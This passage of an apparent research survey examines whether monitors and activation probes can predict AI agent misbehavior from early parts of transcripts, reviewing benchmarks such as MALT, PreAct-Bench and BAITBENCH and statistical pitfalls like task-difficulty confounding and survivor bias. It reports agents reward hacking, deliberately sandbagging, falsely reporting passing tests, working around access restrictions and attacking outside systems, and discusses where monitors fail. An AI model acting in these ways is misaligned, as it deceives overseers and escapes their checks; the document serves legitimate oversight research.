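A search for serious incidents may also miss milder ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of conduct, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases, some of which involved US government websites, much less severe and says they had minimal impact. They could still be good starting points for replays, since they may show how a model treats a restriction when little is at stake.

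### Assigning exposure to a cheating teammate

Researchers can also test a suspected cause without starting from a particular incident. For example, they might test whether agents learn reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, from one another.

In ordinary logs, agents with cheating teammates might cheat more often for reasons other than copying them. For example, teammates often work on the same task, and some tasks are easier to cheat on. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which agents see a teammate's cheat accepted. Exposure then doesn't depend on an agent's task or tendencies, and it comes before the cheating being measured. If the exposed agents cheat much more often than the others, seeing the cheat is probably the cause. A third group that sees the cheat rejected would show whether agents copy only the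 cheats that succeed.

Watching a network of agents gives weaker evidence of cause than re-running it under varied conditions. In an invented example, 40% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheat, compared with 5% of the rest. An agent's own cheating can lead its neighbor to cheat. If one agent cheats on its own and its neighbor copies it, both count toward the 40%, although only the second imitated anyone. If the neighbor hadn't copied it, the first agent would have counted toward the 5%.

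The gap of 35 percentage points therefore doesn't measure the effect of imitation. To measure that, an experimenter would have to place the first cheaters at random and compare the agents next to them with agents next to honest ones. The experiment would need many separate networks, because agents in the same network influence each other.

As a warning sign, a neighbor's cheating doesn't have to be a cause, but it does have to come first.

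## Predicting harm from the first part of a transcript

Researchers can test warning signs on transcripts they already have by cutting each one before the harm begins, as in the invented example of user protests. Several teams have built benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) that hide the end of each transcript, but they cut in different places, and some leave the harm in the part that remains.

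### Labels for complete transcripts

Most transcript collections label complete runs. One example is MALT, which METR released in 2025 and which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR looked for natural misbehavior by checking suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having models classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case of reward hacking, which left 103 natural examples. Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 runs were harmless, and METR presumes that another 8,229 were, with an expected error rate of 6%.

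METR also wanted examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but found no severe natural cases. So it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave in various ways, and had another model edit the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. The 1,505 prompted runs in MALT can't be used to test foresight, because the model had its instructions before its first step.

When METR tested language models as monitors on these transcripts, the best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless runs, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking. These figures measure detection rather than prediction, because a monitor that reads a complete run can see the cheating itself, usually in the code the agent wrote. That is probably why hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking.

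*SWE-chat* collects transcripts of ordinary work. Its software finds coding sessions in public repositories, and at one count it had gathered 6,000 sessions with 355,000 agent actions. Researchers who label a random sample of these sessions can estimate how common a behavior is among the developers in the dataset. METR warns against using MALT for such estimates, because that dataset was built by searching for misbehavior.

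An estimate of how often a behavior occurs doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen it. If 2% of sessions contain a false report that tests passed, that figure doesn't indicate whether the agent showed signs of trouble ten steps earlier in those sessions.

Labeling complete transcripts is still the right way to establish the outcome, because a grader may need the later steps to recognize that an agent made up a test result. The label can be based on the whole run, as long as the predictor uses only what came before the misbehavior began.

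### Where to cut

A predictive test on existing transcripts has six steps.

1. Label each complete run as harmful or harmless.
2. Find the onset in each harmful run.
3. Cut each harmful run just before onset and each harmless run at a matched point.
4. Remove anything else that gives away the rest of the run, such as the final score or the total running time.
5. Show the monitor only the prefix (the part before the cut) and record its risk score.
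6. Compare the scores with the labels, then repeat with shorter prefixes to see how early the signal appears.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines three points at which the harm could be said to begin in runs where someone steers an agent toward a harmful goal. In the paper's example, an agent steals passwords with a fake email and sends the stolen data to an attacker.

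| Onset | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence onset | The agent first commits to anything harmful | Message 25: it commits to sending the fake email |
| Goal onset | The agent first commits to the overall harmful goal | Message 67: it commits to mailing out the stolen data |
| Execution onset | The agent first uses a tool at or after the goal onset | Message 68: it mails the data |

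Pramod and colleagues define the harm window as the stretch from evidence onset to execution onset. They credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls inside this window. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data was gone.

The harm window is a good target for a monitor meant to stop an agent in the act, but a test of prediction has to cut the transcript before the window opens. If an analyst cut this run just before message 68, the prefix would include 43 messages from the window, including the theft of the passwords, and a monitor could do well just by detecting the theft. Even a cut just before message 25, where the window opens, may be too late, because the agent had drafted the fake email at message 14.

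The right onset also depends on what someone hopes to prevent. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that it will cheat, then edits the test files ten steps later. The written plan can fairly be used to predict the edit, which an operator could still block. But the agent had already decided to cheat when it wrote the plan, so the plan can't count as a prediction of that decision.

Researchers with thousands of transcripts would like a model to find the onset for them, but current models are unreliable at this. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had models mark the risky steps in agent transcripts and accepted any answer within three steps of the right one. The best models scored about 60 and trained people about 90 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed steps and wrongly marked ones.

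*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 got 45% right, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got 45% to 50% in repeated tests. If a model marks the onset even one step late, the prefix can include the harmful act, so people should check any onset a model supplies.

### Invented trajectories with a hidden aim

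*PreAct-Bench* avoids the problem of dating the onset by using invented runs. GPT-5-mini wrote its 1,000 paired trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes), which are five to ten steps long and cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Both trajectories in a pair carry out the same task, but one also serves a hidden objective. That trajectory's early steps have to look acceptable one at a time while preparing for an openly unethical action later. The benchmark's developers also replaced telltale phrases such as "frame as" with neutral wording, so that monitors couldn't recognize the unethical trajectories by their language.

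A monitor sees only the steps before that action and answers "ethical" or "unethical". The developers score its answers with F1, which combines sensitivity (S) and positive predictive value (P):

F1 = 2 × S × P / (S + P)

Their measure, Prefix Foresight F1 or PFF(p), is the monitor's F1 score when it is given the first p% of the steps before that action, so PFF(100) uses all of those steps.

Half of the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that always answers "unethical" has a sensitivity of 1 and a predictive value of 0.5. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.667, while a monitor that always answers "ethical" scores 0. The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five domains, presumably because it called nearly everything unethical.

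| Who or what judged the prefix | PFF(100) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini, which wrote the trajectories | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe of Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations | 0.774 |
| Always "unethical" | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Guardrail models | 0.18–0.26 |

Guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe requests and answers, scored far below 0.667 because they rarely raised an alarm. If at least half of their alarms were right, even the best of them flagged at most about 18% of the unethical trajectories. Their low scores don't mean that their judgments were worse than guessing.

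The human score is probably too high. The developers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the average. Agreement between annotators was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with about 0.64 for two people who are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. People also scored just 0.76 to 0.86 on complete trajectories, which should be easier because they include the unethical action, though the developers may have calculated those scores differently. The results still suggest that many of the trajectories contain clues that a careful reader can use.

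Most models did much worse with shorter prefixes. With 40% of the prefix, which is often only two or three steps, Gemma3-27B had an F1 of 0.17 to 0.34 depending on the domain, and the probe had an F1 of 0.00 to 0.11. The probe may still have had some ability to tell the trajectories apart, because a threshold that is too high for short prefixes can also produce an F1 near zero. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and would have shown whether the probe had this ability.

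GPT-4o, by contrast, scored higher in every domain with 40% of the prefix than with all of it. In the daily life domain, it scored 0.93 with the shorter prefix and 0.62 with the full one. A model that always answered "unethical" couldn't score 0.93, so the first few steps must contain some signal. GPT-5-mini also did well on short prefixes, with scores of 0.76 to 0.90. GPT-5-mini wrote the benchmark's trajectories and GPT-4o rated their steps for quality, so both models may have picked up traces of how the trajectories were made.

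Letting models reason at length before answering usually made them worse at this task. Qwen3-30B's score, for example, fell from 0.796 to 0.588. The developers examined the reasoning behind missed cases and found that models often evaluated each step in isolation or accepted anything that looked like an official procedure.

The developers also calculated how the monitors would perform if only 8% of trajectories were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical trajectories. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but just 35% of its alarms would be correct. No model met the developers' standard overall, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical trajectories and have at least 70% of alarms be correct.

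The 8% comes from the share of user requests that are malicious, and agents may misbehave much less often. If 1 run in 1,000 were harmful, then at Gemma3-27B's error rates, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### Prefixes that include the first risky action

Wang and colleagues study harm that arises without an attacker or a malicious user, which is closer to what this field means by misbehavior. In one of their examples, an agent looks up a hotel's address, gets an error message and gives the user an address anyway.

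Most of the 596 trajectories are invented. The researchers started with safe trajectories in settings such as banking and travel booking, inserted one to three risky steps, and had a model rewrite the rest to fit. The trajectories average 24 steps. Three reviewers checked each invented candidate, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a monitor would encounter in practice.

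The best score was 80.3 out of 100 on complete transcripts and 64.4 on prefixes. The score is the average of the F1 values for recognizing risky cases and safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model on complete transcripts and within 0.1 points of the best on prefixes. Its published scores are detailed enough to work out its error rates.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Complete transcripts | Prefixes |
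|---|---|---|
| Score | 80.3 | 64.4 |
| Risky cases flagged | 88% | 40% |
| Safe cases wrongly flagged | 24% | 6.5% |

The prefixes test early detection rather than prediction, because Wang and colleagues cut each risky trajectory after its first risky action. There were 400 risky and 136 safe complete transcripts, but 400 prefixes of each kind. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored about 82 on a balanced set of complete transcripts with the same error rates.

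The model missed 60% of the risky cases when it read only the first part of each transcript, even though that part included the first risky action. It caught most of them when it read the complete transcripts. Much of its success on complete transcripts must therefore come from later steps, which contain further risky actions and their consequences. Cutting the transcripts before the first risky action would probably lower the scores further.

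### Real runs that end in failure

Researchers have more data on real runs that failed at their task than on real runs that involved misbehavior. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on agent runs from four benchmarks, labeled only with each run's final result. The monitor sorts each step into one of a few event types, keeps a running summary of the events and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

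The researchers set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. On average, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of the failed runs, depending on the benchmark. It also raised alarms earlier than older methods, which mostly raised them just before the run ended. A language model that judged the same kind of prefixes without training for the task did much worse.

This is good evidence that a monitor can warn of a bad result before the run is over. But Huang and colleagues cut the runs before the final verdict, which may come long after the run went wrong. In one failed run of 20 steps, the alarm went off at step 13. The agent was trying to restore a phone's picture messaging and kept repeating repairs without changing the faulty network setting, so the monitor may have been detecting a failure already under way.

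Task failure can also be a misleading substitute for misbehavior, because an agent that cheats well gets recorded as a success. Huang and colleagues checked customer-service runs against five rules for tool use and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A monitor trained on final results would learn to treat such runs as safe.

Zhao and colleagues compare what an auditor can learn before, during and after a run. Before the run, only the agent's settings are available, and the auditor's task is to pick out permissions that the agent doesn't need. This differs from predicting failure, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the other two stages. To compare "during" with "after", the researchers used the same runs, labels and methods, and changed only how much of the run each method was given.

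On 376 coding runs, a method based on a run's size and how its steps depend on one another had an AUROC of 0.74 after a quarter of the run and 0.80 at the end. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete run, so the information the methods used there was too weak to recognize failure afterwards, let alone predict it.

The early result on the coding runs is less impressive than it looks. Failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter, and a model that used only size reached 0.79 after a quarter of the run. Zhao and colleagues cut each run at a quarter of its eventual length, so the size of the prefix reveals the full run's length, which nobody knows while an agent is still working. They say that a good score at this point doesn't amount to a real-time alarm.

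### Reading a model's internal state

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes each word. Researchers can train a probe, usually a simple weighted sum, to estimate from these activations whether a harmful output is coming. The activations are available before the model finishes its answer, so a probe might give a warning when the text so far shows no sign of harm.

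*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers can be used to predict if the final answer will be unsafe. A probe of the model's activations did significantly better than people, large language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning, which often misled them. The probe also worked well on early parts of the reasoning. The result held across model sizes and families and on several sets of safety tests.

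This predicts the final answer, and an operator could use it to stop the model before the user sees anything. But the harmful content often appears in the reasoning as well. If the onset of harm is defined as the first harmful sentence of the reasoning, some of the probe's success is detection rather than prediction. It would be useful to compare the probe with a predictor that is given only the user's request, since some requests are much more likely than others to get an unsafe answer.

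In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for reward hacking in three small models. They trained two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two versions by their activations, and applied it to versions trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Its classifications of these versions' answers matched GPT-4o's judgments fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95.

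Such a probe partly learns to recognize which version is running. A company already knows which model it has deployed and wants to know which of that model's answers will involve cheating. The F1 scores also don't show how early the probe could have given a warning, because they come from averaging its output over a complete answer.

The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. A probe that gives early warning for one model may therefore give very little for another.

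The probe in *PreAct-Bench* uses the same technique, but on the activations of a Llama model reading a trajectory written by GPT-5-mini. It can detect only what the text reveals to an outside reader, whereas the other two probes have access to the model that produces the harmful output. Its weak results on short prefixes are therefore weak evidence about whether a misbehaving model's own activations would reveal the misbehavior.

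### From invented trajectories to natural ones

The studies disagree about how early a warning is possible, and much of the disagreement arises because they try to predict different outcomes and cut off the transcripts at different points.

| Study | Transcripts | Outcome | Where the prefix ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | Invented | Openly unethical action | Before the action |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly invented | Risky action | After the first risky action |
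| Huang and colleagues | Real runs on benchmarks | Task failure | Before the final verdict |
| Zhao and colleagues | Real runs on benchmarks | Task failure | At 25% to 100% of the eventual length |
| *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* | Real answers to safety tests | Unsafe answer | During the reasoning |

The studies agree that most monitors do worse when they see less of a run, and that good performance on complete transcripts is a poor guide to performance on prefixes. Off-the-shelf guardrail models do badly on prefixes in both benchmarks that tested them. However, none of the studies tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's natural misbehavior from a prefix that ends before the misbehavior starts. The work on unsafe answers comes closest, but it covers single answers, not long runs.

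Invented trajectories can't fill this gap, because whoever writes one knows how it will end. GPT-5-mini had the hidden objective in its instructions and included preparations for it from the start. An agent in a real run may have no harmful aim until something goes wrong. In one of the incidents that Anthropic re-ran, the model began attacking outside systems only after its intended target shut down. Nobody could have found that intention in the earlier steps, though a monitor might have learned that a shutdown makes an attack more likely.

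The planted preparations probably make invented trajectories easier to predict than natural ones, while removing telltale wording makes them harder. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that its benchmark could overstate or understate the task's difficulty.

Invented data can also contain accidental clues. Zhao and colleagues found that in one of the six sources for their collection of agent settings, the tool the agent needed always came first in the list. Keeping the first tool and flagging the rest caught all 510 unneeded permissions without error, but this rule would be useless on other data.

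Invented trajectories are still useful for comparing monitors under identical conditions and finding obvious weaknesses. A monitor that misses a planted risky action probably shouldn't be trusted to catch a real one. But scores on invented trajectories are a poor estimate of how predictable natural misbehavior is.

MALT could support a small test of that question. Researchers could find where the reward hacking starts in each of the 103 natural cases, cut those transcripts just before that point, and compare them with the 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, cut at matched points. An AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, or more if many runs share the same tasks. Researchers would have to be careful with words such as "hack", because METR used them to find some of the cases, much as user protests helped define the harm in the earlier example.

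## How task difficulty and other leaks inflate scores on logged runs

Cutting transcripts before onset keeps the aftermath of the harm out of the predictors, but a monitor can still score well without using any information about how a run is going. The first few steps usually reveal the task, and some tasks go wrong far more often than others. For example, a monitor tested on MALT's natural cases of reward hacking could get a high AUROC just by identifying the tasks on which cheating is easy.

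Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary task failure, using public datasets in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. Their figures don't apply directly to misbehavior, but the same arithmetic holds for any outcome that is more common on some tasks than on others.

### Two tasks, twenty runs

In their example, the same agent attempted two real programming tasks ten times each, failing once at the first and nine times at the second. A score based only on the task's failure rate, with no information from the individual run, would be 0.1 for all ten runs of the first task and 0.9 for all ten of the second.

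There are 10 failed runs and 10 successful ones, so the AUROC is an average over 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run | 81 |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Successful run | 0 |
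| All | | 100 | | 90 |

The AUROC over all runs is 90/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because every pair is a tie. The score would not help someone watching one of these runs decide whether to stop it.

The first figure is the pooled AUROC and the second is the within-task AUROC, which counts only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. They are related by

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

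where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, and A_cross is the AUROC over the other pairs. In the example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, which gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

The more tasks a dataset has, the smaller w becomes. With 500 equally difficult tasks, 1 pair in 500 would come from the same task. In real datasets w is smaller still, because an agent succeeds every time at some tasks and fails every time at others, and those tasks contribute no same-task pairs. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different combinations of model and task. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking perfectly on the pairs that shared the same model and task, but did no better on the others, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

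Many datasets contain only one run per task. Then w is zero, and the pooled AUROC includes no same-task comparisons at all.

Epidemiologists would call task difficulty a confounder. Agents may get more error messages on hard tasks and also fail those tasks more often, so error messages would predict failure even if they were equally common in the successful and failed runs of each task. Comparing runs within a task removes this effect, much as comparing patients of the same age removes the effect of age.

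### How much the first steps reveal

The largest dataset in the study has 80,036 runs by three Llama models on 3,591 programming tasks.

| What the score uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The task description and project name | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| The first 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
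| The first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that uses no information from the run has the highest pooled score. In a second dataset of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

Monitors built by other researchers did no better. EarlyEval, a released system, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so its predictions could only have been based on the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC on the second dataset was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes of the agent's activations averaged about 0.51. Overall, early monitors had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. The tests on one dataset were precise enough to make a probe AUROC above roughly 0.55 unlikely, but they couldn't rule out a weaker signal.

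*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in models that reason through mathematics problems. A probe of the activations after four tokens (words or pieces of words) predicted whether the final answer would be right with a pooled AUROC of 0.85, but within problems its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On a much larger collection of 192,315 solutions, Bulut scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score had an AUROC of 0.87, even though it didn't use the text of the problem or the solution. Published AUROCs for probes of this kind range from 0.79 to 0.95, so those results could come largely from recognizing hard problems.

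Another probe, fitted separately to each problem, did detect a small signal within problems, mainly in 3 of the 22 examined, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first.

### Later steps, weaker agents and familiar tasks

The signal within tasks grows as a run continues, at least for some agents. It is also stronger for weaker agents. Across 17 models in a third dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. Even so, a monitor that works well on a company's small, cheap model may not work as well on the company's best one.

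Training an agent to predict its own success may mostly teach it which tasks are hard. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating accurate confidence while it played text-based games. In a game about household chores, the pooled AUROC of its confidence over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward, but its within-task AUROC did not detectably improve. In a second game, the within-task AUROC over those steps rose by 0.07, which suggests that an agent can learn to predict more than task difficulty.

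*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that successful and failed runs of the same task differ recognizably. The researchers collected 50 runs of each task from each of three models and gave a classifier about 33 of each 50, labeled as successes or failures. On the remaining runs of the same task, the best classifier for each model and benchmark had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95.

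Those runs were complete, so this is detection rather than prediction. Gill and colleagues also trained a version that reads unfinished runs and gives a verdict only when it is confident. On customer-service tasks, it stopped 45% of runs early, and 84% of its verdicts were right. On medical tasks, it performed close to chance. It is also easier to score well on accuracy than on within-task AUROC, because always predicting failure is quite accurate on a task where most runs fail.

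The labeled examples probably explain much of the difference from the earlier results. A monitor given many good and bad runs of one task can learn what a bad run of that task looks like. Companies often have such examples when they train a model, because they run each training task repeatedly. But they will seldom have several harmful runs of the same task unless the harm is common.

### The same problem in reward hacking

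Misbehavior also depends heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of data-analysis task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but not the score on hidden data. In the first, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. In the second, the test data contained near copies of the training data. In the third, the labels were random, so an agent could beat chance only by fitting its answers to the visible test.

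AI judges found reward hacking in 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% of the runs on the three tasks, respectively. At those rates, a score based only on the task would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.80. A monitor that reached 0.80 on these runs might therefore have learned only to tell the tasks apart.

Prasad and colleagues also compared runs with the same model, kind of task, amount of data and prompt. Agents that cheated had marked more of their experiments as worth keeping, and this count distinguished cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.76. This suggests that logs contain some signal of cheating even among runs on the same kind of task. But the count covered the complete run, so the result shows detection at best, not prediction. The judges could also read the same logs when they decided which runs involved cheating, so label leakage may have inflated the score.

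*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid answer files and exploitable bugs in three puzzle games, then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, the agents exploited these flaws more often as the difficulty rose. If harder games also lead to more failed moves, failed moves will predict cheating when runs from all difficulty levels are pooled, even if they don't distinguish cheating runs from honest ones at any single level.

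### Checkpoints that reveal the final length

Researchers often test how early a monitor works by scoring it after a quarter, half and three quarters of each run. These cutoffs leak the run's final length, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' coding runs. At the quarter mark, a monitor gets 5 turns of a 20-turn run and 25 turns of a 100-turn run, so it can multiply the number of turns by four to get the final length. The final length helps predict the outcome if failed runs tend to be longer or shorter than successful ones.

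Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding a published monitor called Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 when tested after a quarter of each run, but 0.566 when tested after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the runs, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Testing every run at the same turn, such as the fifth or the tenth, fixes the problem.

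Run length can also distort results when researchers score each step separately and label it with the outcome of its run. In Hathidara's household game, about 20% of runs succeeded, but only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. Failed runs must have been about four times as long on average, and nearly all late steps came from them. Across all steps, the step count predicted the outcome better than the agent's confidence did, but over the first three steps it did no better than guessing. An operator can count steps while an agent is working, so the step count doesn't rely on information from the future. But a confidence score that predicts no better than the step count may not be adding anything.

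### Short runs that drop out

Fixed checkpoints create a different problem, because runs that have already ended can't appear at later ones. In the dataset of Llama runs, 79,929 runs lasted at least 2 turns but only 35,554 lasted 20. The monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 at turn 2 to 0.653 at turn 20, but the later figure covers only the runs that lasted that long.

An invented example shows how this can create an apparent improvement. Suppose that in half of all failed runs the agent gets stuck in a loop, and in the other half it quickly submits a wrong answer. A monitor gives every looping run a high score and all other runs the same low score. At turn 5, the looping runs rank above all the successes and the quick failures tie with the successes, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. By turn 20, the quick failures have ended and only looping runs remain among the failures,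 so the AUROC is 1, although the monitor still scores runs the same way.

This is survivor bias, as in the survey that missed patients who had died. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for it by following only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC in this fixed group still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so this part of the improvement did not come from shorter runs dropping out.

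The runs missing from a late checkpoint may be the most important ones for studying misbehavior. If an agent deletes a database at step 3 and ends its run at step 6 by reporting success, a test at step 20 will not include that run. A good score at step 20 therefore doesn't show whether a monitor could have caught the deletion.

### An audit of clinical-trial forecasts

Old records can also inflate scores in ways unrelated to task length or difficulty. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models how likely each of 675 large cancer trials was to be completed rather than stopped early. About three quarters were completed. Fezzi distinguished three reasons why such forecasts can look better than they are.

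One leak is that a field may have been updated after the outcome. The trial registry first lists how many patients the organizers plan to enroll, then replaces this with the number they enrolled. A trial that stops early usually has fewer patients than planned. Because the registry keeps every old version of each record, Fezzi could compare the two numbers.

| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
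| Planned enrollment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrollment | 0.659 |
| Actual divided by planned enrollment | 0.755 |
| A conventional statistical model using many fields | 0.716 |
| The same model without enrollment | 0.556 |

Most of the conventional model's apparent skill came from enrollment, which reveals a trial's outcome even though it looks like part of the design. Agent logs can have similar fields, such as the total cost of a run.

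The language models relied much less on enrollment, but they had memorized many of the trials. When Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrollment from the descriptions, the models could still give the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of trials. Their forecasts were about as good with only the registry number and title as with the full description without enrollment.

Testing on the trials with the newest posted results didn't solve this, because nearly all of them had ended before the models' training cutoffs, and Claude Opus 5.5 could identify 66% of them. Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials whose final status first appeared in the registry after GPT-5.5's training cutoff in December 2025. Without enrollment, the models' AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.90 on the original trials and 0.57 to 0.72 on the new ones.

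The models' inability to recall outcomes may not explain the whole drop, because the new trials were also of a different kind. Claude's training data ran until June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. Claude led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01 on those 93, but by 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should be larger on the 93. But only 9 of the 43 trials were stopped, so the larger lead may be partly luck.

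The choice of metric can also hide poor forecasts. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, not on whether its probabilities are right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUROC of 0.77 on the original trials with enrollment included, but it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², penalizes this overconfidence. Here p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. DeepSeek scored 0.223, which is worse than the 0.193 from forecasting 84%, the completion rate of older trials, for every trial.

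All three problems could affect a language model that monitors agents. If its training data included published transcripts or news about the incidents, a test on old cases would partly measure its memory. A company that weighs the chance of harm against the cost of a human review needs accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking.

### Deciding what to allow

A predictor that only recognizes risky tasks can still be very useful before a run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed this for task failure by replaying recorded runs with a limit of 2 million tokens. An agent that tried 500 programming tasks in turn solved 53 of them. When it chose tasks using another model's record and its own results so far, it solved 162, close to the 173 it could solve by choosing with the true success rates. These selection policies were given each task's average token use in advance, which a real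 operator wouldn't know exactly.

Stopping runs early helped much less. Adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Real early monitors had reached a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. When the researchers simulated better monitors, early stopping began to help only at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

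Those thresholds are for saving computing power, so they don't carry over to misbehavior. Preventing the loss of a company's data is worth far more than the tokens in one run, so even a weaker monitor could be worthwhile. But serious misbehavior is much rarer than task failure, so a larger share of alarms would be false, and interrupting an agent can itself do harm.

Task-level predictions are still useful. A company that had seen the results of Prasad and colleagues could divide its data so that no user appeared in both parts, or have someone check every result from that kind of task, without knowing which runs would involve cheating. A new kind of task has no such record, and a prediction from its description alone may be weak, as the 0.598 for programming tasks suggests. Task-level predictions also don't help a company choose which run to stop when a task is too useful to forbid and goes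 wrong only once in a thousand runs.

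## Early measurements in the laboratory checked against later behavior

AI researchers can run the equivalent of a cohort study in a laboratory, where the wait is short and they can count every case. They measure a possible warning sign in a model, then give the model many more queries or train it further, and record how often it misbehaves. The later misbehavior can't have caused the sign, but the researchers may still choose which sign to report, or what level counts as an alarm, after seeing the outcomes. A sign is more convincing if it also predicts misbehavior in a new model or training run that wasn't used to choose it.

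### The chance that a query gets a harmful answer

A company may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If only one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, the test will probably not include such a query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a test that produced no harmful answers.

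Their method uses the fact that a model's answers vary, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. A test with one answer per query records only whether the behavior occurred, while elicitation probabilities also distinguish a query that would produce harm once in a thousand attempts from one that would do so once in a billion.

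Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much evaluators can miss by looking at a single answer. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one attempt | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
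| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

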